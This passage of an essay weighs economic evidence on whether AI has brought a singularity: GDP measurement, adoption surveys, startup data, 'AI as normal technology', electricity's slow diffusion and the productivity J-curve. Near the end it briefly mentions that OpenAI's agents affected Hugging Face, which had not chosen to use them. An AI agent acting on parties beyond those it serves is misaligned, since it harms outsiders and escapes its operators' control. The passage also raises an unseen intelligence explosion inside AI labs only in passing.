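Altman's answer, as Sanders reports it, is that AI is "massively deflationary", so GDP may fall while the quality of life improves a great deal. This is the first row of the table, where computing gets so cheap that it shrinks as a share of spending. He is right that total spending could fall. But statisticians adjust real GDP for price changes, so a service that costs half as much still counts in full if people use as much of it. Real GDP would exclude the gain mainly where a free service replaced a paid one,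 or where quality improved in ways nobody measured.

Those gaps are real, and AI may widen them. But if GDP can fall during a singularity, then rapid growth can't be necessary evidence of one, and supporters of the argument need another measure, such as how long people live or how many hours they work.

### How many businesses use AI

Survey data also count against the view that AI has already transformed the economy. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is rising gradually, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day.

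McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* comes closest to measuring financial results. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though the models improved greatly over the same period. That share is higher than the Census Bureau's figure for companies using AI at all because the two surveys cover different groups. The Census Bureau includes many small firms, such as restaurants and builders, while McKinsey's respondents tend to work for larger companies.

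Stripe's figures show much larger changes. Kahn reports that the number of companies formed through its incorporation service more than doubled, and that new sign-ups rose 50% in a year, the largest jump ever. The median business that joined in 2026 earned 50% more than the median business of 2025 had at the same stage. But Stripe's data cover only its own customers, who are unusually likely to run online businesses, and it may have gained them from competitors.

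An analysis of Census data by the Nasdaq Economic Institute found that one-person firms had increased by 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms stayed roughly flat. The institute attributes the increase to AI agents that let one person do the work of several employees. That is plausible, but a worker who loses a job and starts freelancing also creates a one-person firm. The institute would need to know what these firms earn to separate the two explanations.

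Judged by daily business, change has not outrun society. Most firms haven't adopted AI, and most of those that have are still adapting at their own pace. Supporters of the third reading can reply that slow adoption is their point. Axios reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google warned that AI is advancing faster than political, economic and legal institutions were designed to handle. If AI improves tenfold while a court or a hospital is still evaluating last year's model, the institution has fallen behind even though it works as it did before. The data fit this version of the claim, but the same would be true for almost any major invention, because people have nearly always adopted machines more slowly than engineers improved them.

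### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against the singularity mainly on the grounds that adoption is slow. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. A new model can appear in months, but adoption depends on how fast people learn, organisations rearrange their work and regulators gain confidence. Where mistakes are dangerous, all of this is slow for good reasons.

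Electricity is the standard example of a delay between adopting a technology and seeing large gains from it. In 1899 electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share didn't pass half until roughly 20 years later. At first, factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building around the flow of work.

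People who expect a singularity use the same history to explain away the weak statistics. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) calls the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it the "capability overhang". A company that sells AI has a reason to blame its customers' habits rather than its products, but economists without that interest make a similar argument. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips before it rises. Suppose ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls from 100 units to 90 with the same payroll, and the figures don't count the redesign as output. If output rises to 130 a year later, the statistics first understate the benefit and then overstate it.

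Both sides therefore accept that AI's capabilities have advanced faster than economic statistics reflect, but they disagree about how long the delay will last. Narayanan and Kapoor think the human parts of the process limit how fast adoption can go. The other side argues that AI, unlike the electric motor, can do some of those parts itself, by rewriting a firm's software, training its staff and checking its own output. OpenAI has described the dispute as one between two schools of thought, and it draws on both. It treats AI of about today's ability as normal technology and wants minimal extra regulation for it, but wants special attention for superintelligence.

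The theory of slow diffusion has a serious gap, because an AI company can use its own models to build better ones without waiting for restaurants or hospitals to adopt them. An intelligence explosion could therefore start while national statistics looked ordinary. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, argue that it has not started, because deployed models learn nothing from use, but their argument is about machines rather than the economy. A technology can also affect people who have not adopted it. OpenAI's agents affected Hugging Face, which had not chosen to use them, and mathematicians had to reconsider their careers because of results from other people's models.

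Software is the best place to test the two views because adoption there is already high and, in Clark's account, one person can now build what used to need a team. If the delay is the main reason for the weak statistics, output per worker should start growing faster at software firms first, then in other industries that redesign their work. The delay would be a much less convincing explanation if software firms' productivity still grew at its old rate after several years of heavy use.
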